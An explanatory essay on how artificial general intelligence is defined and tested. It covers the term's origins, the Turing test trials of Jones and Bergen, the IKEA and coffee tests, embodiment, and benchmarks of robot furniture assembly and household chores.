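# How artificial general intelligence is defined and tested: from the IKEA test to team-level capability

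## What does a definition of AGI have to specify?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a human's. OpenAI describes AGI as its goal, governments mention it in their AI strategies, and forecasters predict when it will arrive, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Some would accept a program that can do whatever a person does at a computer. Others would require a robot that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen, or a system that can replace a whole team of experts. Two people can therefore agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

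One way to make the disagreement easier to resolve is to write an *operational definition*, which states what observation or test would show that a system qualifies as AGI. Researchers have proposed many such definitions, which differ mainly because of a few decisions that the researchers did not always realize they were making.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. In it, Gubrud (1997) asked what would happen to military stability once factories and armies could run without people. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant AI that is at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can learn general knowledge and reason from it, and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a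 human mind. He cared about whether the system could take a person's place in tasks like running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle, and did not require it to be conscious or resemble the brain.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who did the most to spread the term "AGI", had not heard of Gubrud's paper when he began using the term. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and needed a better title than "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Pei Wang, another researcher in that circle, preferred "general artificial intelligence". Goertzel avoided the existing term "strong AI" because it implied that all other AI was weak,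 even though Deep Blue was rather strong at chess.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. It is the standard example of what Goertzel and others called *narrow AI*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, that some researchers of the time adopted the term "AGI" to bring their field back to its original aim, which they thought it was losing sight of by training machines on single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI then, remembers the term as an insult to everyone else in the field. She points out that much of the supposedly narrow work, including work on games, later helped to advance machine intelligence in general.

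So people first used the term "AGI" to distinguish such systems from narrower ones, which is much easier than saying how broad a system has to be to count as AGI.

### Six choices

Anyone who wants to turn "as broad as a human" into something checkable has to settle at least six things.

A definition of AGI first has to specify the range of tasks a system must be able to do. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels that refers to a "wide range of nonphysical tasks". As Scientific American notes, they did not say which tasks, or how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one. OpenAI's charter instead refers to "most economically valuable work", which includes bookkeeping but not comforting a friend.

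A definition also has to specify whether the system needs a body, and the word "nonphysical" implies that it doesn't. Assembling flat-pack furniture, as in the IKEA test, takes hands and eyes, so a chatbot can't attempt it. A chatbot can attempt to explain the assembly instructions over the phone, because that is a *cognitive task*, one that a person can do by thinking and communicating, without handling any objects.

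A definition also has to specify the comparison human, the person or group that the system must match. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" based on whether machines could do economically important jobs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, suggested making this concrete with a fixed list of jobs and a vocational exam for each. Probably no single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs, so a machine that passed them all would have matched a whole workforce rather than a typical adult.

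The pass mark covers how well the system must do, how reliably, and on what share of the tasks. Hugh Loebner, who funded an annual chatbot contest, reserved his top prize for a program that could fool half the judges. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges at another event that it was human. The organizers announced that it had passed the Turing test, though it would have failed by Loebner's standard.

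A definition also has to specify what counts as the system. A language model may get a long multiplication wrong on its own but right with a calculator. The software that gives a model memory, tools and repeated attempts is called its *harness*, and a test's result can depend on whether the harness counts as part of the system. In a comparison between a model and a human accountant, it would be odd to take away the accountant's spreadsheet, but less odd to take away the accountant's colleagues. When the colleagues are software, it is not obvious how to distinguish them from tools.

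Finally, a definition has to specify how much time the system gets, both to learn and to perform. MIRI thought that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of those vocational exams if they had a lifetime to train for each one. So the six choices interact, because enough preparation time can turn a weak comparison human into a strong one.

### A definition is not a test

Settling all six choices gives a definition but not yet a test, which is a procedure that someone can carry out on a particular machine in finite time. Gubrud's definition, for example, covers nearly every job in industry and the military. A tester could try a system in a few of them, perhaps in a control room and a cockpit, and would have to infer how it would perform in the rest.

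That inference can go wrong in two ways. A condition is *necessary* for AGI if every AGI must meet it, so a system that fails is not an AGI. A condition is *sufficient* if only an AGI could meet it, so a system that passes is one. Under most definitions, following a conversation from one sentence to the next is necessary but far from sufficient. Winning a marathon quiz against experts might be neither, because a database with a good search function could win and a capable adult would lose.

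Passing a test may be insufficient for AGI, unnecessary for it, or both, and critics of a test usually have one of these faults in mind. Those who call it too easy are denying that a pass is sufficient, while those who call it too hard or beside the point are denying that a pass is necessary.

### Why one hard task does not stand in for the rest

Early AI researchers hoped that success at a single hard enough task would be nearly sufficient for general intelligence. MIRI collected two examples. Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people very close to machine "ultra-intelligence".

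This was a reasonable guess from the evidence they had, which came from humans. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, a pattern that many psychologists attribute to a common "g factor". A chess grandmaster can also almost always make a sandwich and understand a joke. In humans, a hard task works as a proxy for easy ones because the same kind of brain does all of them.

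A machine that does one task well may lack other abilities we'd expect in a person who can do it. IBM's engineers built Deep Blue to choose chess moves, and they didn't need to teach it anything about sandwiches. Newell and his colleagues had considered that a machine might play chess using a trick as different from human methods as the wheel is from the leg, but they saw no sign of one. Similarly, MIRI writes that an AI scientist of the 1960s might well have taken a self-driving car as proof of AGI, without foreseeing that Google would map almost every road in the country beforehand.

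An AI system has an *uneven ability profile*, which people in the field often call jaggedness, if it is very strong in some abilities but weak in others that humans find easy. MIRI's extreme case is an imaginary "Kludge AI" that a team assembles from the best narrow programs available. It is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. A tester who happened to choose one of those few tasks would see a spectacular result but learn almost nothing about how the system does on the others.

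But unevenness alone can't disqualify a system, because most people are also good at one or two skilled tasks and bad at most others. MIRI instead objected that the Kludge AI would not necessarily be able to apply what it learned in one domain to another, or handle fairly arbitrary new problems. Some psychologists doubt that a single general ability exists at all. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because abilities such as fast learning and long-term planning can conflict. Goertzel himself concedes that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general.

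If that is right, no machine will ever have a flat profile, so anyone defining AGI has to say how severe a weakness they will tolerate. The choice of pass mark affects this. An average over many tasks lets brilliance at mathematics make up for incompetence at scheduling a meeting, whereas a rule that the system must pass every task disqualifies it for a single persistent weakness.

### The Turing test as a worked case

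The oldest and most discussed test illustrates these problems. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a human and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably identify the human.

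Turing's proposal handles several of the six choices fairly well. The range of tasks is huge, because the interrogator can raise "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor" that fits into text, and can probe whatever looks weak. Typing removes the need for a body. Turing suggested five minutes of questioning. He was vague about who the interrogators and the human witnesses should be, and scholars have argued over the details ever since.

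Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at the University of California San Diego, have run the most careful series of Turing test trials on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots. They began with a simplified, two-party version in which the interrogator talks to one witness and judges whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4, with its best set of instructions, passed in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In a controlled follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), GPT-4 passed 54% of the time and humans 67%.

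A two-party result is hard to interpret because an interrogator who calls everybody human gives the machine a perfect score. Turing's three-party design avoids this problem because the interrogator knows that exactly one witness is human and has to choose between them, so pure guessing would produce a score of 50%. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first circulated in 2025, used this design with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. Interrogators chatted with both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human. A typical game had only eight messages.

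Some of the models received only a short prompt, which gave some background information and told them that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the *persona* of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

| Machine witness | Share of games in which interrogators chose it as the human |
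|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A score near 50% could also mean that interrogators weren't paying attention. ELIZA's 23% is good evidence against that, since interrogators usually picked the real human over it. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly above 50% in both groups, which means interrogators picked it over the real human more often than not. In a later run with fifteen-minute games, GPT-5 scored 59% and ELIZA 17%. Both GPT models passed by the standard that Turing's readers had argued about for 75 years.

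Almost nobody concluded that the question of machine intelligence was settled, and the data support that caution. Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry, but Jones and Bergen found that 61% of games involved small talk and only 12% tested knowledge and reasoning. The test is attractive on paper because interrogators can set a wide range of tasks, but they mostly didn't. When they explained their verdicts, they cited writing style and the flow of the conversation. One of the more reliable clues was that a witness who didn't know something was likely to be human, so a well-informed machine has to pretend to know less than it does.

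The bottom two rows of the table are more awkward still. GPT-4o is enormously more capable than ELIZA on any ordinary task, and without a persona it did no better. A test that cannot tell those two apart is not tracking ability, at least at that end of the scale. ELIZA's wins mean that fooling an interrogator in a single game is not sufficient for intelligence, and GPT-4o's losses suggest that it isn't necessary either. (Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, and they did not expect that of an AI.)

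What counts as the system also matters a lot. GPT-4.5 scored 73% when a human had written it a character to play and 36% without one. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the pass, because every AI system needs instructions and developers could train the persona into the model. That seems fair for imitation, but an ordinary person can work out how to seem human without a page of instructions. Bergen told UC San Diego, in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models may lack the ability "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

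Jones and Bergen think the models could not have won through surface style alone, because in the three-party game a machine has to seem more human than about half of the actual people it meets. This is a decent argument that the models are very good at short conversation, but not that they can do bookkeeping or learn a new job, which no interrogator checked. In their view, the test now measures *humanlikeness*, or more exactly how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. They propose harder versions, lasting hours, with expert interrogators and money at stake. Those would raise the pass mark and extend the time allowed, but they would still test whether a machine can pass for a person.

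## What do the IKEA and coffee tests require, and must an AGI have a body?

Participants in the Turing test communicate by typing, so a machine can pass without a body, but two other well-known tests require one. In the *IKEA test*, a machine looks at the parts and instructions for a piece of flat-pack furniture, then controls a robot that assembles it. In the *coffee test*, a robot enters a home it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. Most adults can do both, while a chatbot that can draft a contract can't attempt either. People disagree about whether this shows a gap in the chatbot's intelligence or only that it lacks a body.

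### Where the two tests came from

Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* credits the IKEA test to Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, though Marcus shares the credit with others. In January 2015, he and two computer scientists, Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso, gathered about 50 researchers in Austin, Texas, to plan a successor to the Turing test. They settled on a competition with several events because, as Marcus argued in *Am I Human?* (2017), no single test could measure intelligence, just as none could measure athletic ability.

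Marcus called one of the proposed events the "Ikea test" in an interview for Vice's *The Plan to Replace the Turing Test with a Turing Olympics*. The fullest proposal for such an event came from Charles Ortiz, who directed an AI laboratory at the speech-recognition company Nuance. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016) credit Ortiz with a "construction challenge", in which a robot must build something from a bag of parts. Marcus therefore seems to have named the test, while Ortiz developed the detailed design. Some people credit the "flat pack furniture test" to Tony Severyns instead, and Analytics India Magazine's *5 Ways To Test Whether AGI Has Truly Arrived* describes it without naming a proposer. The clearest published evidence of the test's origin points to the Austin workshop.

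In Ortiz's test, according to John Pavlus's sidebar to Marcus's article, a robot would first build a structure from a pile of parts, using spoken, written and illustrated instructions. It would then get toy blocks and increasingly open requests, such as building a wall, then a house, then a garage attached to the house. After each of these tracks, it would have to explain what it had done. Nautilus' *Goodbye Turing Test, Bring On the Turing Decathlon* describes a version that requires less dexterity, in which the robot reads the instructions, picks the right piece and holds it while a human teammate turns the screw.

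The organizers did not present any of these events as a definition of AGI. Veloso told Vice that she didn't expect one program to enter all the events in the first year, and Rossi said that the real goal was to advance AI. Later lists, including Wikipedia's, turned the event into a test for human-level AGI.

The coffee test began with a 2007 PC World interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever manage to make coffee in a stranger's home. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel, Goertzel and nine others (2012) turned his remark into a procedure and called it the Wozniak Test. MIRI quotes a shorter version from another 2012 publication by Goertzel and colleagues, in which the robot has to enter an average American house and "figure out how to make coffee", so some lists credit the test to Wozniak and others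 to Goertzel.

### Assembling furniture, step by step

The cognitive part of the IKEA test is whatever a person could contribute by watching the furniture pieces through a camera and telling a helper with good hands exactly what to do. The rest depends on the body or on skill in moving it.

The machine first has to read the diagrams, which a person could do without any physical work. IKEA's instructions are mostly wordless drawings, so the reader has to work out from a flat picture how the parts fit together in space, and notice details such as which side of a panel has the holes.

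The robot then has to match the drawings to the objects on the floor, where two screws may differ by a few millimetres and the left and right panels may be mirror images. This is mostly a perception problem, but hardware matters too. People often identify a part by picking it up and turning it over, so a robot with a poor gripper sees less of the part.

The booklet makes planning easier by giving the order of the main steps. The machine still has to think through where to lay the panels and what will hold one side upright while it fastens the other. Ortiz's requests with toy blocks come with no booklet, so they are a much harder test of this kind of thinking.

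Handling the parts takes more than thinking and hardware. Suppose a wooden dowel jams halfway into its hole. A person feels which way it is leaning, wiggles it and pushes again, and stops before the chipboard splits. To do this, a robot needs a strong and precise enough gripper and probably some sense of touch, which are hardware. It also needs to turn what it senses into the right movement within a fraction of a second. This is the job of a person's nervous system or a robot's software, but the person on the phone could hardly describe it to the helper. Motor control is therefore a skill of the controller, though most people wouldn't call it thinking.

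Finally, the machine has to detect and fix its mistakes. If the back panel won't slide in, the cause may be a shelf that went in backwards four steps earlier. Finding the cause and deciding how much to take apart are cognitive tasks, but pulling out the dowels requires hands. A scripted machine is likely to do badly here because its programmers can't list every possible mistake in advance.

A demonstration can skip some of these steps and still look as impressive. In 2018 a team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore got a robot to build an IKEA chair called Stefan. Bach reported in *Watch a Robot Complete Your Most Frustrating Task* (2018) that the researchers first gave the robot instructions describing how the pieces fit together. The robot planned and carried out the assembly, but humans had done the work of figuring out how the pieces fit, which a person would normally do by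 reading the booklet.

### Coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen

In the full coffee test, as Adams and colleagues wrote it, the robot has to knock or ring at the front door, explain itself to a householder with no special knowledge of robotics, and wait to be invited in. Then it has to find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

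Much of the coffee test requires thinking, and some of it requires manners. The robot has to understand a gesture towards a cabinet, and respond sensibly if it has knocked on the wrong door or isn't welcome. It may also find that the coffee pot's lid is missing, and then it needs to understand how the pot works well enough to know that a drip pot can be used without its top but a percolator can't. Other parts of the test depend more on the robot's body and how well it controls it, such as crossing a room without hitting a pet, or pouring from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup.

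Unlike the IKEA test, the coffee test provides no instruction booklet. Adams and colleagues stress that the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them". For example, it might discover that the only clean mug is in the dishwasher, which no one mentioned when setting the task. They set a modest human standard, though, estimating that a ten-year-old who spent a week watching and practicing in various homes could make coffee in the vast majority of them.

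### Does general intelligence need hands?

One argument for requiring a body is that much of what humans do is physical. Nilsson, who proposed the employment test, wrote that human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. Those tasks include laying pipes and lifting patients. If "AGI" is meant to mark the point at which machines could replace human workers, a definition that excludes physical tasks would fail to cover many workers' jobs.

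A second argument is that homes vary too much for a machine to rely on memorized routines. Adams and colleagues accept that developers might build in a database of every coffeemaker ever made, but they think it would be prohibitive to program the movements for each one, given all the different counters, containers and cups. The roboticist Brooks makes a similar point with an imagined care robot for the elderly, which would have to adapt to a particular person, their relatives and visitors, and the details of their house, and keep adapting as the person aged.

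This is a good argument for testing machines in places they haven't seen before, but it doesn't clearly show that they need hands, because unfamiliar software can also defeat memorized routines. Adams and colleagues themselves also proposed testing adaptation with video games. The system has to learn games that its developers did not know about beforehand, using only the screen, the sound and the controller.

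Some people make a different claim, that a machine could only *become* generally intelligent by having a body. Brooks, in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, traces the distinction between embodied and disembodied intelligence to a report that Turing wrote in 1948. Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev, in *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, argue that the perceived need for embodiment is limiting the development of AI. This dispute is about how to build an AGI. Even if a machine had to learn in a body, it might keep what it had learned after the body was removed, and a machine that learned entirely from text could still control a robot well.

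The best-known objection to requiring a body is that a person paralyzed from the neck down would fail both tests, yet nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Any definition that counts such a person as generally intelligent therefore cannot require passing these tests.

I think defenders of the tests can accept this and still argue that general intelligence requires some understanding of physical objects. The paralyzed person may know a great deal about kitchens, and could tell a carer which cupboard to try and why the percolator isn't working. The example therefore shows only that someone can be generally intelligent without working hands. A tester could check a machine's understanding of objects by letting it direct a human helper through the assembly, which would cover nearly every step of the IKEA test except motor control.

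The other common objection is that the gripper may cause a failure, since a system could understand the furniture perfectly and still drop the screw. But bad hardware doesn't explain every failure, because AI systems also struggle in simulations, which have no physical gripper to slip or wear out. Princeton AI Lab's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes BuilderBench, in which an AI agent has to learn to control a simulated robot and build a given structure from blocks. Agents based on models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash got some of the blocks into place but failed the hard tasks, which required them to form new hypotheses and try different strategies. AI companies have released stronger models since then, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

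The main cognitive definitions do not require physical work. On Google DeepMind's scale, a system reaches the "competent" level by outperforming half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. A system without a body can be an AGI under definitions like these, but a definition that covers all paid work would also require it to be able to control a suitable robot.

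### Putting a human at the controls

One way to deal with the gripper problem is to compare the AI with a human who operates the same robot remotely. Both get the same cameras, arms, furniture and time limit. If the human can build the bookcase with that robot, the robot's hardware doesn't explain the AI's failure to build it.

| | Human operator succeeds | Human operator fails |
|---|---|---|
| **AI succeeds** | The AI matches a person who has the same body | The AI uses this body better than the operator can |
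| **AI fails** | The AI's perception, planning or motor control is too weak | The hardware may be inadequate, so the result reveals little about the AI |

Suppose the operator makes coffee in 18 of 20 homes and the AI in 6. Then in at least 12 homes, the AI failed with a body that the operator had used successfully. A tester would want several attempts in each home, because a single failure could be an accident.

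This comparison can put the human at a disadvantage. A remote operator usually works through a screen and hand controls and may feel little or nothing of what the gripper touches, while the AI can read the robot's sensors directly. The operator may therefore fail because of the controls, even when the robot's arms are adequate for the task. Someone using the equipment for the first time would also set a very low standard, so the tester again has to choose which human to compare the AI with, a typical adult or a trained operator.

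Even a fair comparison would not show which part of the AI was weak. To find out, a tester could let the human choose each step while the robot's own software carried out the movements. If the robot then succeeded, the AI's planning or understanding was probably the problem. Adams and colleagues proposed something similar for a virtual school student, with hidden staff able to take over speech and gesture recognition so that testers could focus on learning and social understanding.

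*Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test* is a partial precedent. Participants in its experiments had to tell when a human was controlling Sony's robot dog AIBO. This measures whether the robot's behavior seems human-controlled, so it shares a weakness with the original Turing test. For furniture assembly, it is better to check whether the bookcase stands up, regardless of who seems to be controlling the robot.

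### What a pass would show

Passing the IKEA test with a single product would show very little about generality. Engineers could build a machine for one chair, with the position of every screw worked out beforehand, and it might assemble that chair faster than any human but be unable to assemble a table. Testers could address this by choosing the furniture at random after the developers finish the system, and by including products that were not on sale when they trained it.

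Ortiz thought his construction test was essentially impossible to game unless someone put instructions for building everything on the internet. That has largely happened for commercial furniture, since IKEA publishes its assembly manuals online and a model may have seen them in training. Success at the reading and planning steps is therefore weaker evidence that the model can handle something new, although a robot couldn't learn from the manuals how to free a jammed dowel.

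Adams and colleagues similarly claimed that the only reasonably economical way to pass the coffee test would be to build a robot with general learning skills, which could then learn any similar household chore. This is a prediction about engineering costs, and such predictions have failed before, as when Google made automated driving easier by mapping the roads in advance. A company could likewise train a robot on recordings from thousands of kitchens, so that it handles coffee machines very well but can't do laundry. A tester can easily check for this by asking the robot to do a different chore after it serves the coffee.

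A robot that passed the coffee test in many unfamiliar homes, and then managed the laundry, would show broad ability in physical work, but not that it could keep accounts or write a legal argument. The ten-year-old in the comparison can't do those things either. Whether that matters depends on which human the robot is compared with, because a ten-year-old is generally intelligent but couldn't replace an adult workforce. One of the forecasting website Metaculus's criteria for general AI combines assembling a model car with other tests, so it doesn't rely on physical skill alone.

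## How close are machines to assembling furniture and working in a home?

A robot put together the frame of an IKEA chair in 2018, and companies now publish videos of robots folding laundry and loading dishwashers. The IKEA and coffee tests are harder because the machine has to cope with a product or a kitchen that nobody prepared it for. The results below are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what people did for the machine in advance and whether its makers or someone else measured its performance.

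### Robots that assemble furniture

The Singapore team bought the 2018 chair, the Stefan model mentioned above, from a local store. *Can robots assemble an IKEA chair?*, by Suárez-Ruiz, Zhou and Pham, describes a setup made entirely of standard industrial equipment: two robot arms with simple grippers, a force sensor at each wrist, and a 3D camera. The team placed the parts at random, and the robot found them by matching computer models of the parts to the camera's view.

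The most delicate job was pushing wooden pins into tight holes, where an error of 2 mm is too much. The robot found each hole by touch. It pressed the pin gently against the wood and slid it along a spiral path until the resistance vanished, which meant the pin was over the hole. Then it pushed the pin in until it detected the bottom. All 28 insertions worked. The whole assembly took 20 minutes and 19 seconds, and the robot spent more than half that time calculating how to move its arms without hitting anything.

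The robot could do this for only one chair. The team hard-coded the order of the steps, which they say took considerable engineering effort, and Scientific American reports that they wrote the robot's program themselves, without machine learning. They hoped a later system might work out the order from the manual, or even from a picture of the finished chair. They describe only one complete run, filmed in a single take, which isn't enough to tell how often the robot would succeed.

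Five years later, a group in South Korea and California tried to get robots to learn assembly. In *FurnitureBench*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2023) designed eight pieces of furniture modeled on IKEA products, which any laboratory could make with a 3D printer. Because the robot had only one arm, they simplified the job by altering some pieces to suit one hand and fixing an obstacle to the table for the robot to brace parts against. They also used a plain green backdrop to keep the scene the same across laboratories.

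The robot also had help from people, who steered its arm through 5,100 successful demonstrations totaling 219.6 hours. The researchers then trained the robot on recordings of these demonstrations, either to imitate the operators or to learn which actions led to success. When it attempted a whole piece of furniture, even the best method completed an average of only 2 out of 12 subtasks, such as grasping a leg or inserting it. Screwing in a leg was especially awkward because the robot's wrist can't turn very far. The robot had to turn the leg a quarter of the way round, let go, grip it again, and repeat this at least five times.

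The trained robot also performed worse when its setup changed. Ten people each built a copy of the setup from the instructions, and in these copies the robot achieved on average 84% of its original performance on a short task. Heo and colleagues found that it was sensitive to changes in the background and camera positions, both of which would be different in a living room.

The Singapore robot could handle a dowel reliably because engineers had programmed every step. The FurnitureBench robots had much less of this help and usually failed early in the assembly, even on furniture they had trained on. In the IKEA test, a robot would have neither a programmed sequence nor familiar furniture.

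### Can a model understand an assembly that it can't perform?

The thinking involved in assembling furniture can be tested without a robot. *Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models with multiple-choice questions about videos of people building IKEA furniture. Some questions asked which parts end up touching, and others asked in what order the person had connected them. The largest group tested whether the model could track parts. The model saw two frames from the same video, with the parts labeled differently in each, and had to match the labels that referred to the same part.

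The test had 602 questions about 50 videos. Humans scored 94.18%, but this slightly overstates how well one person would do, because the researchers asked three computer science students each question and used the majority answer. The best model, InternVL3-78B, scored 41.03%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 37.71% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 32.89%, while random guessing would have scored about 26%. On the tracking questions, GPT-5 did no better than chance. *Flat-Pack Bench* reports that three students gave the same answer to 80% of the questions, so vague wording is unlikely to explain the models' failures.

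More recent models have done much better on a different test, the Furniture Assembly Benchmark. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, published it in September 2026 after trying an informal version at a staff retreat. At the retreat, staff laid out and labeled the pieces of an IKEA product, then asked AI systems to find the step in the manual that first used each piece, according to Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks*.

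The researchers first planned something close to the IKEA test, in which a model would give assembly instructions and a person would follow them. Proto Thema's *Μπορεί η AI να συναρμολογήσει ένα έπιπλο IKEA;* cites Greg Burnham of Epoch as saying the results were often chaotic. So the researchers instead asked the models to find mistakes in furniture that people had assembled. They thought this was closer to real use, since a mistake matters little if someone spots it in time to fix it.

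They assembled three IKEA products, deliberately made some mistakes, and took 60 photographs along the way. Sometimes they continued building after a mistake, so that it was no longer in the most recent step. The model receives one photograph, the official manual, a tool for zooming in and a Python interpreter, which lets it run small programs. It has to decide whether anything is wrong and, if so, at which step and what. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini : lequel repère le mieux les erreurs de montage IKEA ?* gives these scores:

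| Model | Score on the Furniture Assembly Benchmark |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025 | 28% |

An increase from 28% to 80% in about ten months is very large, even on a small test. The order of the top models is less certain, because a gap of ten points is only six photographs. Epoch warns that it is hard to know from 60 photographs of three products how well the results apply to other physical tasks.

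The errors also differed between families of models. IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* reports that Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen models almost always assumed something was wrong, whereas earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models often found no mistake. A helper that always reports a mistake would eventually be right, but its false alarms would make it exhausting to work with. IKEA's complexity rating did not predict which products were hard for the models. The camera angle, the subtlety of the mistake and how much was built after it mattered more.

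GPT-6 Astra took a median of three minutes per photograph, which is slow for someone holding a shelf in place. Xataka's *Tenemos un nuevo "benchmark" para la IA* also points out that the test measures whether a model can check a person's work, but not whether it can plan an assembly and carry it out. The chaotic instructions in Epoch's first attempt suggest that planning may be much harder, though later models may do better than the ones Epoch tried.

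The 41% on Flat-Pack Bench, which uses videos, can't be compared directly with the 80% on Epoch's test, which uses photographs. None of the three models at the top of Epoch's table took Flat-Pack Bench, and they might well beat its published scores. But photographs don't test whether a model can follow a part while someone turns it over and carries it behind a table, which was GPT-5's worst category. A robot constantly has to follow the parts in its own hands this way.

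### What robots can do in a home

Epoch has also reviewed what robots can do physically. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, collected evidence up to February 2026 on robots that act without human control. They rated each task on a five-step scale, from "early research stage", where robots have shown only fragments of the task, to "production deployment", where robots do it commercially. Six of the tasks were household chores:

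| Chore | Rating | What robots had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Putting things away and making beds in unfamiliar homes, often after a failed first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loading a dishwasher or wiping counters, but never the whole job |
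| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Carrying a bag out, but not lifting it from an indoor bin or closing it |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Pouring water, some of it onto the leaves and the floor |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Grilling meat or making a sandwich, but no pasta or salad |

The most reliable robots did very narrow jobs. A robot from the company DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4% and no human help. Success rates were much lower on a varied set of chores. The company Physical Intelligence trained robots to attempt several tasks from the "Robot Olympics", a published list of challenges for robots. Its robot unlocked both a lockbox and a door with a key, which the challenge's creator had called "a crazy hard precision skill". Across all the Olympic tasks that the company tried,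 the robots succeeded only about 52% of the time, which is too low to leave them unsupervised in a home.

Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck, except in laundry and tidying, is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, rooms and tasks without much retraining. Physical Intelligence reports that one of its systems folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and that another, trained on data from about 104 homes, could tidy homes it had never seen. But a new room may be easier to handle than a familiar object in an unfamiliar state. Nobody had tested whether the kitchen robots could handle dried food instead of fresh, or a dishwasher that was already nearly full.

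The robots were also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, and folding an inside-out T-shirt took them about 20 times as long. Rivière and Denain don't think speed is the main obstacle to selling household robots, because a slow robot can work while its owner is out. This is reasonable for a product, but a robot that takes hours to make coffee has arguably failed the coffee test.

Much of this evidence comes from the companies that make the robots. Rivière and Denain reviewed published results and interviewed roboticists, but did not run the robots themselves. They note that most robot demonstrations are short, heavily edited clips, which makes a one-hour unedited video of Figure's humanoid sorting packages unusual. They also looked for signs of preparation, such as Physical Intelligence's robot turning the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the company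 had trained it on those particular locks. Such a video shows that the robot is physically capable of the movement, but not that it could open a lock it wasn't trained on.

### Independent tests with language models at the controls

A few outside groups have run the same tasks on several AI models and counted the failures as well as the successes. In late 2025, the company Andon Labs tested whether language models could direct a robot to help with errands such as passing the butter. Jacobs explains in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* that the robot was a vacuum cleaner with a camera and a laser scanner. The model only had to choose between simple actions, such as moving forward, turning, driving to a location or taking a picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 40% of the tasks, while humans completed 95% under the same conditions.

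As in the earlier comparison with a human operator, the humans' success shows that the robot's hardware didn't cause the models' failures. When a charging dock didn't work, one model produced long monologues about its falling battery charge instead of a practical plan. However, all the models tested are now more than a year old.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a more recent test in which models control a much more complicated body, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Each model gets five practice attempts at each of ten household and industrial tasks, and can keep only the notes and code it wrote while practicing. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The model can't succeed by memorizing a single room, so the test addresses one of the main weaknesses of company videos.

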